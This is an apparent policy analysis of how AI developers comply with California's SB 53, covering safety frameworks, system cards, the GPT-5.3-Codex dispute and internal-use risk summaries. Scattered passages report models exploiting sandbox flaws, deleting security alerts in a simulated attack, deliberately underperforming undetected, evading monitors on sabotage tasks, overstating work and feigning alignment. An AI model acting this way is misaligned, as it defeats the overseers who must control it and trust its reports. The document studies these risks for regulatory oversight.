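| Internal governance | Safety Advisory Group; oversight by a board committee | Risk owners and periodic audits | Risk owners and compliance reviews | All four have oversight provisions |
| Internal use | Covered "in some cases" | One sentence | No separate passage | Not compared; Meta's risk assessment considers closed deployment |

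OpenAI addresses all ten subjects at least briefly, as xAI did in December. The statute only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a sentence on each may be enough to comply. The most specific passages concern biological and chemical weapons and the security of model weights, subjects that companies had worked on for years before the law. Companies' policies were also already vague about how much risk is tolerable before the law, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this vagueness in every policy it scored.

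The frameworks come closest to restating the statute when they cover incidents and governance. OpenAI says it detects incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and describes how it investigates the cause. It commits to report incidents to the state "within the required deadlines", which the law already requires. xAI's June text is similar. Both companies describe their internal governance as practices "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", although the disclosure is meant to show what those practices are. OpenAI does specify that material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

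By contrast, the Attorney General can measure whether a company has met a numerical limit like xAI's 1 in 20. This may be why xAI dropped its numbers, but the company has given no reason, and it rewrote the document around the European code at the same time.

The frameworks cover internal use in the least detail. xAI's December framework had one sentence on assessing it, in which the company promised to review risks such as evasion of oversight before "extensive rollout". The June text has no separate passage on internal use, although xAI's general promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable extends to "the use of the model". OpenAI applies its process to internally deployed models "in some cases". The risk in those cases is that a model circumvents oversight, but OpenAI does not explain which cases qualify. These passages are the main public account of how the two companies conduct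 the assessments they must summarise confidentially for Cal OES.

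## Transparency reports published with new models

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a system card can serve as the transparency report. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with their main releases anyway, so their legal disclosures appear in much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, many of them on subjects the law does not mention, such as coding benchmarks and the model's welfare.

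The statute doesn't require a developer to mark the passages that satisfy it, or to send the card to a state office. Anyone checking compliance has to search the card for each required disclosure.

### Basic information about the model

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven basic items. The table shows where they appear in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while only vetted users can access Mythos directly.

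| Required item | Where it appears | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Cover | anthropic.com |
| Contact route | Section 1.3 | A link to the support page |
| Release date | Cover | 1 September 2026, the date of the card |
| Languages | Section 1.1 | Claude is "multilingual", and quality varies by language |
| Types of output | Section 1.1 | Text only |
| Intended uses | Executive summary and section 1 | General use for Fable; work by vetted users in restricted fields for Mythos |
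| Restrictions on use | Section 1.3 | A link to the Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses |

These items would fit on half a page and reveal little about safety. The entry on languages is the least informative, because the statute requires "the languages supported" but Anthropic lists none in that entry. It reports scores on two multilingual benchmarks near the end of the card.

In section 1.3 of the card, Anthropic names California's law as one of the regimes its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses. It does not call the card a transparency report there, and it refers only to "models that fall under applicable regulatory regimes" without saying whether this model is one of them. Anthropic presumably thinks it is, since it then tests the model against the framework's thresholds.

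Anthropic seems to reuse this text from one release to the next. The card for its latest flagship, Fable 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the card, found no meaningful differences in the opening section.

### Assessments of catastrophic risk

Large frontier developers must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their frameworks, and the results. In the Fable 5.1 card, most of this material is in a chapter called "RSP evaluations", named after Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic applies the thresholds from that policy and from its compliance framework together, so one set of tests serves both.

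The first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic reports these results for Mythos 5.1:

- On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.
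- On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens.

Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the threshold and treated it as if it had. The company rates the risk with safeguards in place as low but not negligible.

A model crosses the next threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic gives no numerical cutoff. Biology experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also found order-of-magnitude scaling errors, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that the model's weak original ideas and poor judgment keep it below the threshold.

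Mowshowitz agrees with the same decision on Mythos 5.2, but complains that nobody can tell what higher score would have met the threshold. This is a fair criticism of the card as a legal disclosure, because although Anthropic publishes far more results than the statute requires, a reader could not derive the conclusion from them.

Another threshold covers AI research done by AI. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. In September, Anthropic found that neither condition was met. Its main evidence on replacement was its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1, which often presented guesses as facts and overstated how complete its work was. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests for this threshold because recent models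 have beaten the best human scores on many of them.

Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI, and it has not seen one. That conclusion became harder to accept in November because, according to Mowshowitz, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is still below the threshold. METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling, so it does not refute Anthropic, but the upper end of the range is well above a doubling.

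Anthropic is less definite about other risks. The card's executive summary describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's strongest models yet in cybersecurity but doesn't assign them to one of the framework's tiers. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. The card has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, although both the framework and California's definition of catastrophic risk include them. This isn't necessarily a violation, since the law only requires summaries of assessments the company has made.

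#### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, opens by rating Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

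However, this rating comes from the voluntary Preparedness Framework. The law requires assessments under the statutory framework, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. That document describes its third cyber tier in similar words, so a Critical model probably belongs in that tier, but OpenAI does not say so in the card's overview.

According to the overview, Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the ability to evade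 such monitoring as one criterion for loss of control, but OpenAI does not relate the finding to a tier in the overview.

### Outside evaluators

The statute asks for "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none could therefore comply by disclosing that fact.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Several outside organisations helped with the biological tests. Frontier Design Group, for example, ran an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a task in designing RNA sequences, for which it had results from 57 human participants.

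METR assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic reproduces its findings at length. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had 10 business days to test the model on three tasks, and it used a source of information that it could not disclose. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

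METR did not set out to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic printed METR's note saying so. METR (2026) repeated the disclaimer when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. It added that Anthropic did not pay for that evaluation but could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR also did not assess whether Opus 5.5 had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developer intends. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers but does not mention these limits.

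Outside testers can still find problems that a developer would not otherwise have to publish. A partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the card "for transparency".

### Safeguards and redactions

The last required item is a summary of the other steps a large developer took under its framework for the model. In Anthropic's card, these are mostly safeguards against misuse: software that screens conversations as they happen, controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic also kept the extra restrictions on biology research that it introduced with Mythos 5, even though it judged both models below CB-2.

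OpenAI describes measures that it began before releasing Astra, as its Preparedness Framework requires for a Critical model. It encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, and automatically alerts staff who can stop a task. OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules.

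The redactions that matter most to Anthropic's September conclusions are in a separate document, the *Risk Report* (2026) it published in August. Anthropic bases its view on the pace of AI research partly on internal measures that it describes as sensitive, and it removed many of them from the report's public version. The company issues such reports under its voluntary policy. California requires developers to describe and justify redactions only in documents they publish to comply with the law, and it is unclear whether a voluntary report counts as such a document when a system card relies on it. A developer could therefore keep its card free of redactions by moving the sensitive evidence elsewhere.

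Anthropic allows some scrutiny of its redactions that the law does not require. In an April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company said that its technical employees could see the redacted text, that some external reviewers would also receive it, and that it would ask all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

### Which releases need a report

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the duty to report depends on making a model available to a third party. A release to a few selected customers therefore counts, unless its main purpose is development or evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, covers a model that the company did not release generally. Anthropic's August risk report covers two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release publicly. These models do not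 need a transparency report if only Anthropic's staff use them.

Anthropic says it publishes a system card with every model release, which mostly avoids the question of when a modified model needs a new report. It issued full cards for Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November, although it presented the later versions as upgrades. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, another upgrade, is dated 22 September, the day of the launch. The amount of testing varies, however. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies for a model that does not advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the result.

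OpenAI extends existing cards instead. On 22 September it added an appendix to the Astra card on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An appendix can satisfy the law if it contains the required items and appears by the time of release. The dots may not have needed one, since OpenAI describes them as built on existing models, and the duty applies to models rather than products.

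The law is least clear about versions that give an existing model more computing power when it answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro. For the next model, GPT-5.5, a summary of the card by the website 4o4-ai says that OpenAI evaluated the Pro version separately only "in certain cases", where running more computation in parallel could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

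The missing coverage of GPT-5.4 Pro broke the law only if Pro was a new or substantially modified model, a question SB 53 does not settle. The law defines frontier models by the computing used to train them. If Pro had the same weights as GPT-5.4 Thinking and merely used more computing on each answer, OpenAI could argue that it had not modified the model. A regulator could reply that catastrophic risk depends on what the system can do, and that users pay for Pro because it can do more.

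Developers also correct their cards after release, and California has no specific procedure for this. Some corrections affect the required disclosures. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, gave the risk from misalignment as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June. In its August risk report, it raised its assessment of the risk to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. An honest mistake like the one in June would probably fall under the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI both list corrections in change logs.

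## The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken its own framework came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not implemented them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February, along with OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" it complied with the law.

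OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework was apparently the only framework it had published when SB 53 took effect, so the law would have required the company to follow it. In the reply Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the document means but not that it was binding.

### Why OpenAI rated the model High

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

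OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three main tests. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 percent, up from 87 percent. The largest gain was in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. No earlier OpenAI model had passed the company's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

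Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was already planning in December as though each new model could receive this High rating. The company therefore had about two months to revise any unclear requirement for High models before it had to apply one.

### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table for each rating, with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The dispute is about how the two columns relate in the row for High cybersecurity capability, and about a note OpenAI added in the system card.

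| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | OpenAI must have safeguards "against misalignment", of the High standard illustrated in Appendix C.2, for "large-scale internal deployment" |
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
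| System card, note on internal deployment | The safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. It includes deceiving people when the attack requires it.

The case against OpenAI has four steps:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which nobody disputes.
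2. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI describes in the card a monitoring system covering "all internal Codex usage" on its standard software, and it did not argue there that this usage was too small to count.
3. The monitoring did not meet the required standard. It reviewed the model's activity without blocking it in real time, and OpenAI concedes that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.
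4. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on autonomy. If High cyber capability alone triggers the requirement, OpenAI probably broke its framework. If the requirement also depends on long-range autonomy, OpenAI complied as long as the model lacked it.

The clause concerns use inside OpenAI, so the public release on 5 February did not itself trigger it, and OpenAI could not have avoided the problem by keeping the model in-house.

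Some evidence supports OpenAI's reading. The row's only stated reason for misalignment safeguards is a danger that arises together with long-range autonomy, and it would make sense to require the safeguards only where that danger exists. The column is also headed "guidelines", although its entries begin with "Require". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but added "probably", so at least one outside reader was unsure about the clause months before the dispute.

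However, the rest of the framework favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put one condition in the requirement itself, large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy there too. Appendix C.2 lists five claims OpenAI can use to show it has dealt with misalignment, one or more of which may be enough. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. It would be odd to offer this as a way of meeting the requirement if the requirement did not apply to models that lack this ability.

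The appendix also narrows the practical difference between the two readings. Under both, OpenAI could use GPT-5.3-Codex widely in-house if the model lacked long-range autonomy. But on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked it in a safeguards report, with evidence and an assessment of the remaining risk, for its Safety Advisory Group to review. OpenAI's reading required such a report only if the company found that the model had long-range autonomy.

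### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company used proxies because it had no robust tests for the capability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

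The best outside evidence for OpenAI comes from Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model did not complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often found a plausible way in, but it lost track of its reasoning between stages and failed to adapt when its early assumptions were wrong.

Other results in the system card point to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model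 was much better at sabotage than its predecessors, though it rarely acted deceptively. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

None of these results shows the full capability as OpenAI defines it. The simulated networks, for example, were easier to attack than a real, hardened target. But the results make it hard to be confident that the model lacked the capability.

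OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated any. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. The framework doesn't require the same standard for both. It classes long-range autonomy as a research category, for which OpenAI had not yet set measurable thresholds.

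### Whether a system card can amend a framework

OpenAI stated in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any uncertainty about its rules before the release.

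Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may change its own framework at any time, but it must follow the version in force and must not mislead the public about its compliance. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition in January and explained why.

The note in the system card probably does not count as such a change. OpenAI presented it as an explanation of what the existing text was meant to say and left the rewording for later. Under the framework's update procedure, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, but OpenAI did not refer in the note to any such decision. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish the modified framework itself. If the note had been a material change, OpenAI would have had 30 days, until 7 March, to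 publish the revised text. The next framework it published, the Frontier Governance Framework, came out on 28 May.

OpenAI could answer that a clarification is not a material change, so it had nothing to republish. That holds only if the April 2025 text already had the meaning OpenAI gives it, which again depends on the comparison in the table's two columns. A regulator could treat the note as evidence of what OpenAI intended, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI wrote the note when it already needed the narrower reading. An amendment in February also would not have excused a breach in January, if employees were already using the model on a large scale then.

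It is unclear how far an honest misreading would protect a company. SB 53 bans false and misleading statements but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which might cover OpenAI's claim that it complied. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, but the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might treat a reasonable misreading as less serious.

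If developers can use the same document that announces a new model to decide what a commitment means, the duty to follow their frameworks constrains them very little.

### What has happened since

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. As of early December 2026, no finding, penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex is public. The state may have examined the allegation and dismissed it, may still be investigating, or may never have looked into it.

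The office has since acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. It announced a subpoena in the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was continuing to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws. In November it sued the company. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. In the introduction, the office accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies" but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53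 could in principle support an unfair competition claim.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording it promised. Zhu's inventory of published frameworks, which runs to about September, lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework. The question also applies to a later general-purpose model, because OpenAI used its safeguards for High cyber capability there too, as its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* explains.

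The disputed clause matters less legally now that OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework as its statutory framework in California. The clause remains in the Preparedness Framework, but California would probably find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaching a voluntary policy.

The Midas Project has since accused OpenAI of breaking the new Frontier Governance Framework too. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In the framework, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier in each. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

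OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, where a reader can infer Astra's tier from its Critical rating, but less so for loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not rate.

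This allegation depends on what OpenAI did internally, not on a disputed phrase about autonomy. Promising to assign tiers does not necessarily mean promising to publish them. If OpenAI never made the assessments, it broke its framework. If it made them but left them out of its system cards, it may have failed to include the summaries of risk assessments that SB 53 requires in a transparency report. Only OpenAI and anyone it has shown its records to can tell which happened, if either did. No enforcement action over the missing tiers is public.

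## Confidential summaries of risks from companies' own use of their models

The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned OpenAI's internal use of a model. Under SB 53, large frontier developers report the risks of such use to Cal OES in a dedicated confidential disclosure, the internal-use summary.

### Why the law covers internal use

Developers use their most capable models in-house before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model, and Anthropic then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity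 partners.

A model used inside the company can also do more damage than a customer's copy. It may have access to the systems that train and test other models, to their weights, and to the company's security controls. Employees sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model or a rogue employee could sabotage research, copy a model's weights out of the company, or use a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack. They expect the gap between internal and public models to widen, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors.

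The July intrusion into Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test, so a model doesn't have to be on sale to harm outsiders.

The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, including why it thinks the safeguards are adequate. The framework describes the review process, but for a model the company never releases, the internal-use summary is the only document in which the law requires it to report what its assessments found.

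### What "any assessment" leaves open

One sentence of SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to summarise "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models, by default every three months. The law doesn't list what the summary must contain, though it lists four things that an incident report must include.

The word "any" means that a company can't choose which of its assessments to summarise. It doesn't set how many assessments the company must make or how thorough they must be, so a short memo and a study lasting months could both qualify. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter arguably has nothing to send, and the law doesn't specify whether it must tell Cal OES that.

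Having to submit these summaries gives companies a reason not to look too closely for risks, since a company that investigates more has more to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from METR about public disclosure. Confidentiality reduces the problem, but a regulator may still dislike the findings.

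The main protection against this is the framework, because a company breaks the law if it promises there to assess internal use and then doesn't. However, OpenAI and xAI say so little about internal use in their frameworks that the Attorney General would have few specific promises to enforce.

SB 53 doesn't define "internal use" either. The wording seems to cover a company's own use of models that it also sells, and Charnock and colleagues think reports should cover this. They focus on models that do what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining key infrastructure, whether or not customers can use those models too. Delaney and colleagues would concentrate on systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released. They acknowledge that the law's computing threshold doesn't make this distinction, and advise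 companies to send at least a brief report on other models above it.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further because it covers only harm from a single large incident. A model that subtly corrupted safety research over many months could do serious damage without causing such an incident. A company could reasonably conclude that an assessment of this sabotage does not belong in the summary unless the sabotage could lead to one.

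The European code of practice is a little more specific. Unlike California's law, it requires signatories to describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

### What is known about the filings

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's public page quotes the requirement to submit these summaries word for word, but does not give the number of filings, the companies' names or their schedules. A company that has been covered since January and uses the default schedule should have sent three summaries by now, with a fourth due around the end of December. A company that chose a longer interval may have sent fewer, and must tell Cal OES its schedule but does not have to make it public.

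Legislators may not know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that analysed the bill. At a hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion on 10 August, seven months after the law took effect, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September. She was referring to the whole law, so her remark isn't evidence that companies failed to send their summaries.

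Anyone can look for a framework or a transparency report on a company's website, but legislators would have to ask Cal OES about the summaries. Cal OES has no express power to pass them on.

### Two proposals for what the summaries should contain

In spring 2026, both groups of researchers proposed what these reports should contain. Charnock and colleagues listed questions in four categories. The table shows their main questions beside examples from a report that Anthropic published voluntarily in April, *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview*. The two papers cite all of these examples.

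| Category | What a developer should disclose | Examples from Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to and differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; their share of the computing used to run models internally | Staff became four times as productive on average with the model |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews | Staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development |
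| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Anthropic accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning and is unsure how much this affected it |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how the company reviews its rules | Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use |

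A regulator can track the capabilities entry over time, although a gain in staff productivity is different from a gain in the pace of research, which METR later estimated. The statement that staff used the model widely is much less useful, because the risk depends on which tasks they gave it and how closely they supervised it.

The entry on written reasoning is the most revealing, because in it Anthropic disclosed a weakness in one of its safeguards. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and training on it can teach a model to write what its developer wants to see. A company that only listed its safeguards could answer Charnock and colleagues' question about mitigations without mentioning such a weakness.

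Charnock and colleagues recognise that their full list could be a burden, and pick four questions to start with:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety mitigations does it use for internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

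They cite existing policies or publications relevant to the first three, but give no example of a company publishing the proportion in the fourth. That proportion may be the best candidate for a required figure, because Cal OES could compare it from one quarter to the next, and a sharp fall would show that people were checking less of the work that shapes future models. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as a change and what counts as a review.

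Delaney and colleagues want an argument as well as answers. They ask developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It should cover both harmful actions by the model itself and misuse by insiders, and for each it should examine three factors:

| Factor | Evidence about the model | Evidence about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Skill at AI research and hacking; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the internal model helps with weapons or attacks than public ones do |
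| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer; past misbehaviour | Background checks; security violations |
| Opportunity | Its permissions; the share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch | Number of people with each level of access; logging; penetration tests |

They expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity depend on controls that a skilled model may learn to get around. In the long run, a company would have to rely mostly on evidence that its model has no inclination to cause harm. That inclination is the hardest thing to measure because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

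This approach is closer to SB 53, which requires a summary of an assessment. A developer could answer all of Charnock and colleagues' questions without concluding that the risk was acceptable. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. However, safety cases are harder to compare between companies than answers to a fixed list of questions.

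Their standard for acceptable risk is also debatable. They would accept internal use that adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools, so the standard becomes easier to meet as public models become more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could similarly justify its own weak governance by pointing to a competitor's.

Both papers treat the quarterly report as a minimum. Charnock and colleagues want a new report after any significant change in internal use or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues propose an update within 14 days if a new system or a serious incident undermines the last safety case, while a routine quarterly report could mostly repeat the previous one. Mythos Preview was used only internally for six weeks. A period that short could fall between two quarterly filings, so without a faster deadline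 Cal OES might first learn of a similar model from the company's announcement.

Neither proposal is binding. Delaney and colleagues say that theirs goes beyond the legal minimum, but that many of their recommendations reflect what companies such as Anthropic have already published. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, describes how it deliberately trained misaligned models to see whether its monitoring would catch them. Anthropic could base its confidential summaries on this report and its August one, but outsiders can't tell whether the summaries contain more or less than the public versions.

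### What confidentiality protects and what it hides

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators made the summaries confidential to address opponents' concerns. But there are also good reasons to keep some of the information secret. Disclosing a sudden increase in the computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy and push competitors to speed up their own work. Someone who knows exactly what a company's monitors look for can evade them, and so can a misaligned model that gets access to the filing. Delaney and colleagues would put details of insider defences in a separate confidential annex, for the same reason companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests.

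These reasons don't justify hiding everything. Anthropic admitted in its February report that its security standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. That is a serious weakness, but the company could disclose it in general terms without explaining how to exploit it. Both groups of researchers think developers can publish high-level or redacted accounts and keep the sensitive details for regulators.

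The Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex after comparing OpenAI's framework with its system card, both of which were public. Because internal-use summaries are confidential, only the company and California's government can compare them with a framework. Other governments cannot see the summaries either, so they have to collect the information themselves, as New York will under its own law.

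Checking the summaries therefore falls mainly to Cal OES. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes quarterly summaries as part of a "continuous feedback loop" between companies and regulators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, similarly describes an approach that trusts companies to disclose evidence and empowers government to verify it. But Cal OES has only weak means of verifying these summaries. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports from developers but not internal-use summaries, and gives it no express power to demand the assessments behind the summaries.

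It is also unclear how many people at Cal OES can judge a technical filing. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined the agency, so it has at least some specialist knowledge. In September 2025 the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported an estimate of $2 million a year for eight staff at the state's Department of Justice, but gave no figure for Cal OES. The estimate may date from an earlier draft, under which incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General.

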